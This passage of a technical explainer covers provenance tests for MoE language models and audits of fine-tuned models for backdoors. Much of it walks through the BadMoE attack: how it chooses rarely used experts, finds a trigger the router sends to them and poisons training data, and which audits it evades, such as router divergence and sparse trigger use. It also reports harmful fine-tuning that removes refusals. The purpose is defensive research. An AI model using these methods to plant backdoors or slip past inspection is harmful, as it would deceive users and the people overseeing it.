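The method reduces each matrix of millions of weights to one number, so each list describing a model has only a few dozen numbers. Correlation ignores the level and scale of those numbers and compares only the shape of the curves, so any two lists that rise steadily will correlate strongly. For example, the lists 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, 12, 13, 17 have a correlation of 0.96. Neighbouring layers also tend to have similar values, so a match across 40 layers is weaker evidence than 40 independent matches would be.

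Models that share a rule for setting the initial weights, a training algorithm and a similar design may well end up with similar curves. The paper suggests that the curves reflect a model's architecture and training procedure as well as its history. Within the Qwen family, it reports correlations from 0.4 to 0.9. The top of that range is close to the 0.927 between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, even though the Qwen models it lists differ in size or generation, so one can't simply be a further-trained copy of another. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B still stood out, but nobody knows how two models with the same design and training recipe, but different random starting weights, would have scored.

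Later tests of the method disagree. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, call it PDF and report that on LeaFBench, a benchmark of related and unrelated models, it detected 99.2% of related pairs at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated ones. But *Who Built This Model?* (2026) reports that, for models of independent origin, PDF "saturates at high values", which would make a score of 0.927 unremarkable. The two papers probably chose different kinds of unrelated pairs, which would matter because a method can easily separate Llama from Qwen and still fail on two models with the same design.

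Other measures of similarity have this problem. *FNF* (2026) found that CKA, a score for comparing the internal activity of two models, was high even for clearly unrelated models. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) examined a test that compares the text models write. Two Pythia models trained independently on similar data had a similarity of 0.798, while one of them and its own fine-tuned version had a similarity of 0.771. The independent pair would have had a p-value of about 0.00001, which would look like very strong evidence that they were related, because the reference models used for comparison were less alike than that pair. The twelve models in HonestAGI's comparison may also have been less alike than the pair it was testing.

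### A test with a known false-positive rate

In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) do without reference models by generating the comparison from the model itself. They test whether they can reject the null hypothesis that two models' weights are statistically independent. They count models as independent if each started from its own random weights, even if both learned from the same data or one learned from the other's outputs.

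The test relies on being able to reorder a network's hidden units without changing its output. Before training, the units are random and interchangeable, and the usual training algorithms treat them all alike. If the same random units had started in another order, training would have produced the same network with its units in that order. A shuffled copy of the first model was therefore as likely to come out of training as the real one. If the second model is unrelated to the first, it should be no more similar to the real one than to a shuffled copy.

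An inspector makes $T$ shuffled copies of the first model, measures how similar each one is to the second model, and compares these scores with the score for the real order. Ignoring ties, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffled copies at least as similar}}{T + 1}$$

If none of 99 copies is as similar as the original, $p$ is 1/100. Independent models would produce such a result by chance once in a hundred tests. This holds for any training data and any measure of similarity. A poor measure makes the test more likely to miss a real relationship, but it doesn't increase the rate of false accusations.

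Reaching very small p-values this way would take a huge number of copies, so Zhu and colleagues also have a faster version. It pairs each hidden unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, then checks whether the paired units are in the same order in both models. In related models, unit 1 tends to pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on, while in unrelated models the pairing is random. A layer with only four units has 24 possible orders, so the probability of a perfect match by chance is 1 in 24. For perfect matches in 32 such layers, the probability would be about $10^{-44}$, and real layers have thousands of units.

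Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on all 210 pairs of 21 dense models with the same architecture as Llama-7B, and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. The three versions of the test gave p-values of 0.98, 0.60 and 0.25 for Llama 2 and the original Llama, which Meta trained separately. The faster versions gave p-values too small for the computer to represent for Llama 2 and Llemma, which had about 750 billion tokens of further training.

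They also ran the experiment missing from the HonestAGI paper. They trained two models with the same design and the same data, but with different random starting weights and data order. They compared the two at four points in training, up to 18 billion tokens, and the p-values were spread between about 0.03 and 0.93, as expected for independent models.

Anyone can defeat these tests by copying a model and shuffling its hidden units. Zhu and colleagues therefore devised another test based on the structure of the feed-forward network, where each hidden unit usually has a row in each of two matrices whose outputs are multiplied together. Any reordering has to move both rows together. The test pairs up the units of two models using one matrix, pairs them again using the other, and checks whether the two pairings agree. It has no mathematical guarantee, but its results on the 141 independent pairs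 were distributed much like true p-values, and its results on the related pairs were close to zero.

This version also works on models of different shapes and on individual parts of a model. Zhu and colleagues used it to trace the layers of Llama 3.2-3B to the layers of the larger model from which Meta had cut them. In principle, an inspector could test the claim about the experts by comparing each Pangu expert with Qwen's feed-forward networks in the same way. A very low value would be strong evidence of a common origin, but a high value would be weaker evidence against one, because long further training could hide it. According to Yoon and colleagues, Huawei's technical report gives 13 trillion training tokens (their own conclusion says 15 trillion), which is at least 17 times as much further training as Llemma had.

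### Tests on upcycled models

Zhang and Goldstein have tested models that are known to have been upcycled. Their method starts with the embedding table, which holds the vector for each token in the vocabulary. For the tokens that two models share, it finds the rotation that best turns one set of vectors into the other. Models with a common origin need almost no rotation, apart from a possible reordering of the vectors' dimensions, whereas for unrelated models the rotation should look random. The p-value is approximately

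$$p \leq n! \; e^{-c^2/2}$$

where $n$ is the length of the vectors and $c$ measures how close the rotation is to a pure reordering. The factor $n!$ allows for the number of reorderings the method searches through. With $n = 896$, $c$ must exceed about 102 before the formula gives anything below 1.

HonestAGI had noticed that Pangu and Qwen split text into tokens differently. In one experiment, Zhang and Goldstein replaced the tokenizer of a small Qwen model with vectors of length 896, reset its embedding table to zeros, and continued training. After 1.6 billion tokens, $c$ was 94.5, so the test did not detect the model's origin. After 3.3 billion, $c$ was 179.6 and the p-value was $10^{-4750}$, because the new vectors had adapted to the old layers. Replacing the tokenizer therefore hid the model's origin only temporarily.

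The method correctly identified every known relationship among 25 models, including those linking Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Qwen2-57B-A14B to their dense sources. Zhang and Goldstein also trained small models on the same data from different random starting weights. The p-values were not significant, but some patterns appeared in the attention matrices. They take this as a sign that shared data can produce similar attention features without copying, which is another reason for caution about HonestAGI's figure.

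Their 25 models included Pangu Pro MoE, so outsiders could at least obtain its weights. They listed it as a model "of unclear origin", a label that describes its documented history, not a result of the test.

*Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) compares singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs. They are harder to disguise because reordering or rotating the weights doesn't change them. The paper's test pairs include dense models that had been converted into MoEs. Bin Adil and Aamir combine singular values with HonestAGI's statistic and two other measures. Their program made no errors on 13 derived models and 107 unrelated pairs. It reports only that the weights are "statistically consistent with derivation", and it shows unrelated pairs' scores alongside each result. They point out that no comparison of weights can detect distillation, in which a new model learns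 from another's outputs.

### What a shared origin leaves open

A very small p-value means that two sets of weights almost certainly had a common starting point. It doesn't show which came first, or whether both came from a third model. Two developers who started from the same random seed could also get a very small p-value. A match in the embedding table or attention weights is weak evidence about the experts, because a developer can keep those parts of a dense model and train new experts from random weights.

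These methods are also of little use for finding a backdoor. Their designers chose features of the weights that further training barely changes, so that a copied model would remain recognisable after hundreds of billions of tokens. A few hundred poisoned documents are unlikely to change such stable features noticeably. Even if Pangu's experts did begin as copies of Qwen's feed-forward networks, that would not show what they learned from the trillions of tokens that followed.

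## Fine-tuned models: finding out which experts were changed

An inspector who wants to find out what later training did to a model needs a comparison that detects every change, including those that tests of origin are designed to ignore. If a trusted earlier checkpoint is available, the inspector can do this mostly by subtracting its weights from the model's. Otherwise, the inspector has to infer the changes from how the model uses its experts, which is much less reliable.

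### Comparing with a trusted checkpoint

A model file stores its weights in labelled blocks of numbers called tensors, such as one matrix of one expert. The inspector subtracts each tensor in the trusted checkpoint from the tensor with the same label in the fine-tuned model. If every number in the result is zero, the two tensors are identical.

Mixtral-8x7B has 32 layers of eight experts, or 256 experts in total. Each expert has three matrices, so an inspector can compare a fine-tuned model with the original checkpoint in 768 subtractions, without running the model. The result is a list of the experts in which at least one number differs. If someone hid a backdoor by retraining a few experts that ordinary text rarely reaches, as in the BadMoE attack, those experts would be on the list. The list is only as reliable as the original checkpoint, but a developer's signed hashes can show that a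 copy is the one the developer released.

The inspector also has to compare the routers, attention and other parts, and look for tensors that appear in only one of the files. Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, tested a method that runs a small trainable branch beside a layer's set of experts and adds its output to theirs. In such a model, the original experts would all match the checkpoint, but the layer's output would be different.

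The form of a difference can show how someone trained the model. A common, cheap method called LoRA changes a matrix $W$ by adding a product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A$$

Here $A$ has $r$ rows, $B$ has $r$ columns, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. For one matrix of an OLMoE expert with $r = 8$, $A$ and $B$ together have 24,576 numbers, compared with about 2.1 million in the matrix. If the inspector can reproduce the whole difference, apart from rounding, from two matrices that thin, the training almost certainly used LoRA or something like it. The inspector can then compare this with what the uploader says about the training.

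The router has one row of weights for each expert, and the changes in these rows give a rough idea of which experts the training drew on. In *Router Sensitivity Under Lightweight Fine-Tuning Identifies Prunable Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), Janati, El Maghraoui and colleagues fine-tuned only Mixtral's routers and measured how much the length of each row changed. They then removed from the original model the half of the experts whose rows had changed least. The smaller model scored 27.5% on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, compared with 16.3% after random removal and 44.8% for the full model. But the signal is crude, as random choice did slightly better when they removed only one expert per layer.

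### What spoils an exact comparison

Full fine-tuning can adjust every weight, so the list of changed experts may contain all 256. The inspector can still rank them by how much they changed, but a large change may come from a large amount of harmless data, and a backdoor may need only a small change.

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. With four bits, each weight is one of 16 values multiplied by a scale it shares with neighbouring weights, so almost every number in the file differs from the original. An inspector who knows the exact method and settings can quantize the trusted checkpoint in the same way, and the unchanged experts should then match. Small changes are harder to detect after quantization. If the permitted values are 0.01 apart and fine-tuning raised a weight by 0.0009, the rounded weight will usually stay the same, but about 9% of the time it will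 rise by 0.01.

Merging combines several fine-tuned models, often by averaging their weights. If one model raised a weight from 0.50 to 0.54 and another lowered it to 0.46, the average is 0.50 and the comparison shows no change. The changes to a whole expert are unlikely to cancel out like this. More often, the inspector can see that an expert changed but can't tell which of the merged models the change came from.

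If someone has reordered the experts, all 256 can appear to have changed. The inspector can check for this by comparing each expert with all eight in the same layer of the checkpoint, which takes 2,048 comparisons. An unaltered expert will match one of them exactly. If someone has also shuffled the hidden units inside the experts, the inspector first has to put the units in a standard order in both files. Each unit has a row in two of the expert's matrices and a column in the third, so the inspector can sort the rows of one matrix by their values and rearrange the other two to match.

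Changed experts are harder to identify when the base model is unpublished. In the DeepSeek study *Let the Expert Stick to His Last*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave DeepSeek-V2-Lite a round of general training before fine-tuning it for particular tasks. Someone who had only the public DeepSeek-V2-Lite and one of the finished models would see the two rounds of changes added together and could not tell which experts the second round had altered.

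### Recovering expert usage without a checkpoint

In *Characterizing Recoverable Expert-Utilization Signatures in Fine-Tuned Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Wang, Li and Li (2026) tried to infer how a fine-tuned model uses its experts on its fine-tuning data, without seeing that data. They present this as an attack on privacy, but an inspector could use the same method. It requires the router's scores and the model's output probabilities for each token, which can be recorded from a downloaded model or from a service that exposes them.

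They measure how heavily the model uses each expert on a given set of texts and record the results in a matrix with one entry per expert per layer. The matrix has 256 entries for Mixtral and 1,024 for OLMoE. They call an expert dominant if its usage is more than 80% of the highest in its layer. For example, if the busiest expert in a layer has a usage of 0.30, any expert above 0.24 is dominant. The other two models they tested were PhiMoE, with 16 experts per layer, and TinyMistral, with six.

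Someone who has the fine-tuning data can easily estimate the matrix. Fewer than 100 examples were enough for a stable estimate in three of the models, and about 1,000 in Mixtral.

To recover the usage matrix without the fine-tuning data, Wang, Li and Li had the model generate 5,000 passages of 512 tokens each from only an end-of-text marker. A fine-tuned model sometimes drifts towards the kind of text it was last trained on. They scored the passages with filters meant to pick out that kind of text, kept the ten highest-scoring passages, and calculated the matrix from those.

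One of the better filters, Zlib-Ref, combines two measures. The first is the compressed size of a passage divided by the fine-tuned model's loss on it. Loss is low when the model finds the text easy to predict, so this measure favours text that is varied but still easy to predict, and penalises repetition. The second is the original model's loss divided by the fine-tuned model's loss, which favours text that became easier to predict after fine-tuning.

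The table gives the results with this filter for Mixtral, fine-tuned with LoRA on CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming examples.

| Parts trained | Cosine similarity to the true matrix | Correlation with the true matrix | F1 for dominant experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and experts | 0.986 | 0.449 | 0.850 |
| Attention only | 0.984 | 0.501 | 0.787 |
| Experts only | 0.979 | 0.258 | 0.755 |

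The high cosine similarities mean little, because all the entries in a usage matrix are positive and load balancing keeps many of them close together. If the true entries typically vary by 20% around their average, guessing that every expert is used equally would score 0.98.

Correlation is a stricter test because it measures whether the two matrices are above and below average in the same places. A correlation of 0.50 means the recovered matrix accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the true one, and 0.26 means about 7%. The F1 scores for dominant experts are better, but if many experts are dominant, labeling every expert dominant would also score fairly well.

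An inspector would probably do worse than the best published scores. A more elaborate filter reached a correlation of 0.558 when training had changed only attention, but about zero when training had changed both attention and experts, and the inspector doesn't know which case applies. Wang, Li and Li also chose one of that filter's settings by trying many values and reporting the best, which requires knowing the right answer.

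Zlib-Ref has no such setting, but it needs the original model's output probabilities, so it can't be used when that model is unpublished. Without the second measure, the correlations were 0.474 for attention and experts together, 0.413 for attention alone and 0.202 for experts alone.

In the tests on TinyMistral and OLMoE, many filters produced a matrix closer to the model's usage on other computer code than to its usage on the fine-tuning data. Wang, Li and Li acknowledge that someone might correctly conclude that a model was fine-tuned on code but name the wrong dataset.

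### Why usage does not identify the changed experts

Even a perfectly accurate usage matrix would not show which experts fine-tuning had changed. When Wang, Li and Li compared expert usage before and after fine-tuning, training only the attention matrices, which leaves the experts unaltered, changed usage most, and training only the experts changed it least. In Mixtral, attention training changed usage mainly in the first four layers and the last eight.

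Attention helps to produce the token's vector, which the router multiplies by each expert's row to get the scores. Suppose the vector has two numbers, the row for expert 2 is (1, 0), and the row for expert 3 is (0, 1). A token with the vector (1.0, 0.1) gives expert 2 the higher score. If training changes attention so that the token's vector becomes (0.6, 0.9), expert 3 gets the higher score, even though its weights and the router are unchanged. Janati and colleagues use this effect by fine-tuning a model with a frozen router and ranking experts by how much their scores change.

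Fine-tuning can also change the experts' outputs while leaving the router's choices almost unchanged, as the ExpertCondenser method did in *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026). It altered those outputs more than the methods it was compared with. Ordinary fine-tuning shifted the routing significantly in the same experiments.

An expert that never runs on the fine-tuning data can't learn from it, but one that runs often may still have its original weights, because whoever trained the model may have frozen it. Wang, Li and Li suggest that an attacker could use recovered patterns to identify the experts shaped by fine-tuning. In the models where they trained only attention, the experts identified this way would still have their original weights.

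### Why a few changed experts are not suspicious

A comparison with a trusted checkpoint might show that only a few experts in each layer differ and that everything else is identical. A targeted backdoor could produce this pattern, but expert-specialised fine-tuning (ESFT) also produces it by design.

Wang, Chen and colleagues developed ESFT after noticing that text from one task tends to use the same few experts. The method runs the model on a sample of the task's data, about 131,000 tokens, and measures each expert's share of the routing. In one version, it picks the most-used experts in a layer until they account for 20% of the selections, then trains those and freezes the rest of the model. Reaching 20% would take 13 experts if the router used all 64 in a layer equally, but only three if the busiest had shares of 9%, 7% and 6%.

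On average, ESFT trained between 2 and 15 of the 66 experts in each layer, depending on the task. Across eight tests of mathematics, coding and specialised work, this version raised the average score from 33.6 to 49.4, while full fine-tuning raised it to 51.0. The model's score for general ability fell from 62.4 to 61.5 with this version and to 58.8 with full fine-tuning. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested only DeepSeek-V2-Lite, so other models may not respond as well.

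Others have since built on the method. *ExpertWeave* (2025) is a system for serving many ESFT models efficiently. Li and colleagues tested three newer models on mathematics and on classifying what users want, and they recommend adapting the experts by default. Changing the experts' weights gave an average score of up to 69.1%, compared with 61.7% for training only attention.

A list of changed experts is more useful if the inspector knows what the fine-tuning was for. They can run the trusted checkpoint on text for that task and see whether the changed experts are the ones it uses most, as they would be after ESFT. If someone says they tuned a model for legal work, but the changed experts rarely run on legal text, the inspector has a reason to ask why.

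Changes to experts that the stated task doesn't use would not prove bad intent, because the developer may have chosen the wrong experts by mistake. When Wang, Chen and colleagues trained randomly chosen experts instead of the relevant ones, the average score still rose to about 46. An attacker could also put a backdoor into the experts that the task does use.

### Harmful behaviour without changed experts

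A model can also become dangerous without any change to its experts. *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2025) examines how fine-tuning affects a model's refusal of harmful requests. Earlier researchers had found that such requests tend to activate particular experts, and that disabling those experts makes a model less safe. Kim and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moved the routing of harmful requests from the original model's routing, and called this shift safety routing drift.

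One study fine-tuned OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite in two ways. The benign training used 5,500 ordinary instructions and answers. The harmful training mixed 500 harmful examples with 5,000 examples of a normal task, summarising conversations. In both cases, the models gave more unsafe answers as their routing drifted. Harmful training caused more drift and a much larger increase in unsafe answers, but drift alone is not evidence of an attack because benign training also caused it.

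Another model judged 0% of OLMoE's answers to harmful requests unsafe before the harmful training and 62% after it. When Kim and colleagues repeated the training with a penalty for safety routing drift, the share after training was only 5%. *SafeMoE*, a set of slides by Kim, Song and colleagues on the same work, also reports that restoring a fine-tuned model's original routing weights made it less harmful. Both results suggest that the change in routing helped cause the harmful behavior.

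The harmful training that took OLMoE to 62% changed only some of its attention matrices, using about a million trainable parameters, or 0.015% of the model's size. Comparing the model with the original would have shown all 1,024 experts unchanged.

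## BadMoE: a backdoor placed in rarely used experts

Unlike the harmful training of OLMoE, the research attack BadMoE changes a model's experts. The attacker chooses two experts in one layer that the model rarely uses on a particular task. The attacker retrains these experts and finds a trigger that the model's own router sends to them. Wang, Pang and colleagues presented the attack in *BADMoE* (2025) and have since revised the paper extensively. The attack usually works, but the revised tests cast doubt on whether the backdoor is contained in the experts.

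### How the attack works

Wang and colleagues consider an attacker who downloads a public MoE model, adds a backdoor and uploads the result to a site such as Hugging Face, advertising it as especially good at some task. The attacker knows nothing about the original training data, but public datasets for the task are enough. After the upload, the attacker can no longer change the model and can only get the trigger into text that a victim's copy will process, for example by posting a product review that a company's model will classify.

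The attacker needs the weights, so the attack can't be used on a model available only through an online service. The victim runs the model with ordinary software and the original router. BadSwitch, an attack from *Who Speaks for the Trigger?*, instead restricts routing to chosen experts, and it had little success when Wang and colleagues ran it with normal routing.

The attacker runs the model on examples of the target task and records which experts it uses least. They then search for a trigger that the router sends to two of those experts. Finally, they add the trigger and their chosen answer to 1% of the examples in a dataset for the task, and fine-tune the two experts and the attention matrices on the full dataset. The router and the other experts stay frozen.

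The model routes less ordinary task text to these experts than to others, so training a backdoor into them should do little harm to its normal answers. If a user later fine-tunes the model on similar text, these experts should also change less.

Mixtral selects two of the eight experts in a layer for each token, so average usage is 25%, and even the least-used expert may run for one token in ten. Someone who tests the model on a thousand ordinary sentences would then run the altered "rarely used" experts many times and see nothing wrong.

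### How much an altered expert can change

Wang and colleagues point out that an expert's routing weight limits its direct effect. Suppose an attacker replaces expert $E_i$ with $E_i'$, and the token's vector $x$ and the router stay the same. The layer's output then changes by

$$y' - y = p_i \left( E_i'(x) - E_i(x) \right)$$

where $p_i$ is the routing weight. If the router doesn't select the expert, $p_i$ is zero and nothing changes. If it selects two altered experts, their changes add up.

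In the earlier example with four experts, expert 2 produced 20 with a routing weight of 0.27, and the layer's output was 12.7. If an attacker makes expert 2 produce 120 instead, the output rises by 0.27 × 100 = 27, to 39.7. With a routing weight of 0.01, the same change would add only 1.

The attacker therefore needs the trigger to give the altered experts a substantial routing weight, the altered experts to produce unusually large outputs, or some of both. An inspector can measure the size of an expert's outputs.

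The limit applies to one layer's output for one token. Later layers could magnify a small change, so the limit doesn't cap the effect on the model's final answer. The trigger takes up only a few input tokens, and attention in later layers has to carry information from those tokens to the positions where the model generates its answer. The experts alone therefore can't change the answer.

### How often it worked

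Wang and colleagues tested Mixtral-8x7B, OLMoE and DeepSeek-MoE-16B, an earlier DeepSeek model with two shared experts per layer, on six tasks. Four were classification tasks: judging whether film reviews are positive (two datasets, SST-2 and IMDB), sorting news by topic (AGNews) and naming the emotion in a tweet. In these, the trigger was meant to make the model give one fixed label, and the success rate covers only texts with a different correct label. The other two tasks used Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and the trigger was meant to make the model either insult the user or refuse to answer.

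The BadMoE paper compares its attack with four ordinary poisoning methods, which add a trigger to the training data but don't target particular experts. For each task, the table gives the attack success rates of BadMoE and the best of the four methods, averaged over three training runs.

| Task | Mixtral: BadMoE | Mixtral: best ordinary method | OLMoE: BadMoE | OLMoE: best ordinary method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
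| Film reviews (SST-2) | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 98.3% | 100.0% | 99.6% | 98.1% |
| News topics | 99.6% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Emotion in tweets | 61.6% | 58.9% | 76.3% | 53.8% |
| Insult | 97.8% | 98.7% | 100.0% | 96.7% |
| Refusal | 99.7% | 96.0% | 99.3% | 98.0% |

Comparing BadMoE with the best ordinary method for each task slightly favors the ordinary methods, because an attacker wouldn't know in advance which one to use. One of them, which used several triggers at once, succeeded less than 10% of the time on IMDB. BadMoE was more consistent, but except on the tweets, it was never more than four percentage points better than the best alternative on these two models. Its largest lead over ordinary poisoning on the Alpaca tasks was eight points, in making DeepSeek-MoE-16B produce insults.

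The results on tweets were much weaker and varied greatly from run to run, with standard deviations of 18.4 points on Mixtral and 19.7 on OLMoE. With three runs per method, BadMoE's lead of 22.5 points on OLMoE is only about one and a half standard errors, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that any of the differences is statistically significant. A method that edits every routed expert in a layer reached 99.0% on tweets with Mixtral, but it reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary tweets to 39.2%, which any user would notice.

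BadMoE did little damage of that kind. On the classification tasks, the backdoored models' clean accuracy was within a percentage point of that of models fine-tuned in the same way without the poisoned examples, except on SST-2, where the backdoored OLMoE did better by more than a point. Performance on other tasks also changed little. OLMoE lost 2.8 points on classifying Amazon products, and Mixtral lost 0.39 points on a measure of summary quality.

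The backdoor also almost never activated without its trigger. Wang and colleagues tested the models trained to insult users on 2,464 inputs without triggers, including code, long documents and text in 15 languages. Mixtral and OLMoE never produced the insult, and DeepSeek-MoE-16B produced it once. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of text could still activate the backdoor accidentally, but a tester would be unlikely to find it by chance.

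The BadMoE paper counted insults and refusals by searching the answers for set words. The results therefore show that a trigger can produce a fixed response, but not whether the attack could steer a model in subtler ways. They also leave open whether it would work on larger models. Kimi K3 has more than 300 times as many experts as Mixtral, so an attacker would have far more experts to choose from, but searching for suitable ones and a trigger would take more compute.

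### Whether the backdoor is in the experts

To test whether the altered experts cause the behaviour, Wang and colleagues replaced both with their clean versions in backdoored models. The attack success rate fell from 98.0–99.5% to 0% (0 of 200 triggered inputs), so the retrained attention could not produce the behaviour without the altered experts.

They also forced 200 ordinary inputs, without the trigger, through the altered experts. If the experts contained the malicious behaviour and the trigger only routed inputs to them, many of these inputs should have produced the attacker's output. None did, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is about 1.5%.

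The backdoor in the finished model therefore depends on the altered experts, but running them isn't enough to activate it. The experts may respond only to the vectors that the trigger produces, or the retrained attention may detect the trigger and pass on a signal that the experts amplify. The results of the two tests fit either explanation, or a mixture of them.

The first result is also weaker evidence for the importance of experts than it looks. Training adjusted the experts and attention together, so each could come to depend on the other. Removing either could then disable the backdoor, even if an attacker could have built one without that part. The comparison with ordinary poisoning suggests that an attacker often could have, since methods that didn't target particular experts did about as well on most tasks.

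The attack also often worked when Wang and colleagues trained heavily used experts instead. In another experiment, they chose two experts that were little used on Alpaca but were the two most used on SAMSum, a set of chat conversations to summarise. The attack still succeeded on 99.8% of triggered Alpaca inputs, and the summaries weren't noticeably worse, even though the model relied heavily on the altered experts to write them.

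In BadMoE, the harmful behaviour depends on the trigger, the route it takes, the two altered experts and probably the retrained attention. The altered experts are therefore not self-contained parts that do harm whenever they run. An inspector who studied them in isolation, or ran them on any amount of ordinary text, might well find nothing unusual.

Experts can still be useful units for tracing causes, as Herbst and colleagues argue. Replacing two of them stopped the attack completely. An inspector who already had the trigger could have used the same test to find which experts the attack relied on, but the test doesn't show how to find a harmful expert without the trigger.

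### Whether rare use is a warning sign

An inspector who checks rarely used experts first would still have many to examine, because they are common in ordinary models. *PRIME* (2026) reports that 24.5% of the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B had near-zero usage, which would be about 31 of the 128 experts in an average layer. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) notes that expert usage usually stays very uneven even when developers train the router to balance it.

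How often an expert is used also depends on the text. Someone who measured usage on SAMSum would have had the least reason to suspect the two altered experts that were little used on Alpaca.

Even when every input contains the trigger, the altered experts may not receive enough tokens to stand out. When Wang and colleagues tested 800 such inputs from SST-2, the usage of these experts was still below the median for all experts. One reason is that a trigger is short. If three tokens in a 60-token input go to an expert that would otherwise have received none of them, its usage rises by five percentage points, so an expert that started near zero would still be well below OLMoE's average of 12.5%. In practice, far fewer inputs would contain the trigger, so the increase would be smaller still.

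Rarely used experts can still be useful. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* reports that keeping only the most-used 75% of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's experts reduced performance on mathematical reasoning by more than 10%. Some methods for pruning, which shrinks a model by removing experts, therefore deliberately keep experts that seldom run but contribute a lot when they do, according to *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026). One leading method, REAP, averages an expert's contribution over only the tokens that reach it, so a rarely used expert can score highly.

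Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested whether usage predicts how much an expert matters. They sampled 200 tokens in each of five layers in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Among the experts the router had selected for each token, they switched off the one with the highest overall usage and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. Then they did the same for the selected expert with the lowest usage. Switching off the more heavily used expert did not reliably do more damage in any of the layers tested in any model.

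Three other statistics, including the average size of an expert's output, did no better. The tests were small enough to miss weak effects and used only text from Wikipedia. Engmann and colleagues also leave open whether the result holds for models such as Mixtral, which have fewer experts and use a larger share of them.

Their results also show that a single expert may matter little on ordinary text. In OLMoE's early and middle layers, they could switch off seven of a token's eight selected experts in one layer and reduce the probability of the correct next token by only about 8% on average. In the last layer, the reduction was about 35%. Pruning can still do damage because it removes experts from many layers at once and for every token, so small errors can build up. An inspector can't establish that an expert is harmless by switching it off and seeing no difference on ordinary text, because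 the expert could still be essential to a backdoor.

A list of rarely used experts is still useful for planning tests, but low usage alone is not a reason to suspect tampering.

### What a trusted checkpoint reveals

Wang and colleagues compared a backdoored Mixtral model with its trusted checkpoint. The two altered experts ranked highest both for change in their weights and for change in the size of their outputs.

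The comparison could not show why the experts had changed. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same parts of the model on the same task without the poisoned examples and compared the resulting changes with the attack's. Across six combinations of model and task, the median ratio of the attack's change to the benign change was 1.001, and the attack produced the larger change in only three. This is unsurprising because 99% of the training examples were clean in both cases. Expert-specialised fine-tuning would also give an attacker an innocent explanation for changing so few experts.

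Changes in how the model runs might be more informative than the size of the changes in its weights. To test this, Wang and colleagues ran a backdoored Mixtral model and a benign fine-tuned one on news articles, and scored each article by how far the model's run differed from the trusted checkpoint's. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen score from the backdoored model is higher than a randomly chosen score from the benign one. A value of 1 means the scores separate the two models perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

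They also set a threshold meant to flag 5% of the scores from benign fine-tuning and counted how many of each model's scores were above it.

| What the inspector compares with the checkpoint | AUROC | Flagged, backdoored model | Flagged, benign model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router's probabilities for the experts (router divergence) | 0.427 | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| How often the router selects each expert | 0.494 | 7.5% | 9.0% |
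| Size of the experts' outputs (output norm) | 0.883 | 55.0% | 1.0% |
| Combined score | 0.729 | 13.0% | 8.5% |

Router divergence failed to detect the attack. Its AUROC was below 0.5 because benign training moved the router's probabilities slightly more than the attack did. Neither kind of training changed the router itself, but both changed attention, which also affects routing. The output norm did much better, flagging more than half of the inputs on the backdoored model and only 1% on the benign one. The altered experts may need unusually large outputs because the routing weight limits their effect, though the audit doesn't test this explanation. Combining the signals worked less well than using the output norm alone.

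The score of 0.883 is promising, but it comes from one model on one task. It measures how well the test separates inputs run on a backdoored model from inputs run on a benign one. To estimate how reliably the test can tell an inspector whether a particular model has a backdoor, researchers would need many backdoored models and many benign ones. Two harmless training runs might also differ in the size of their experts' outputs. The threshold came from a benign model trained in the same way as the suspect one, so an inspector would have to know roughly how the suspect model was trained and repeat that training without the attack.

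Wang and colleagues also tried to tell triggered inputs from clean ones in a model already known to have the backdoor. The combined score had an AUROC of only 0.576 and detected 9% of triggered inputs at a false-positive rate of 5%. This audit suggests that BadMoE is not easy to detect, at least from individual inputs. *Capacity Overflow* (2026) instead asserts that backdoors that redirect the router, including BadMoE, are easy to detect because they make the model behave abnormally.

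Someone who runs the model as a service can examine many inputs together. Wang and colleagues tested this by grouping inputs according to the vectors they produced inside the model. The grouping reliably revealed the attack when at least 10% of the inputs contained the trigger, but not when 1% to 5% did, so an attacker who used the trigger sparingly would escape this check.

An inspector could also examine the direction of the changes, which could differ between an attack and a benign run even when the changes are equally large. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtract a base model's weights from a fine-tuned model's and extract the main directions in which the difference pushes the model's internal vectors. They found that these directions correspond to newly learned behaviours, and that monitoring activity along them can show when the model is using one. Another method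 averages the difference between the two models' internal activity on the first few tokens of generic text, then translates the result into words.

It is hard to tell which of these approaches would be better at finding a backdoor, because their published scores can't be compared. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), researchers had tested the weight-based method on individual inputs to models with backdoors, and the activity-based method on whole models fine-tuned for other purposes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their audit doesn't cover every way of examining weights, routing and activity.

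### Whether more training removes it

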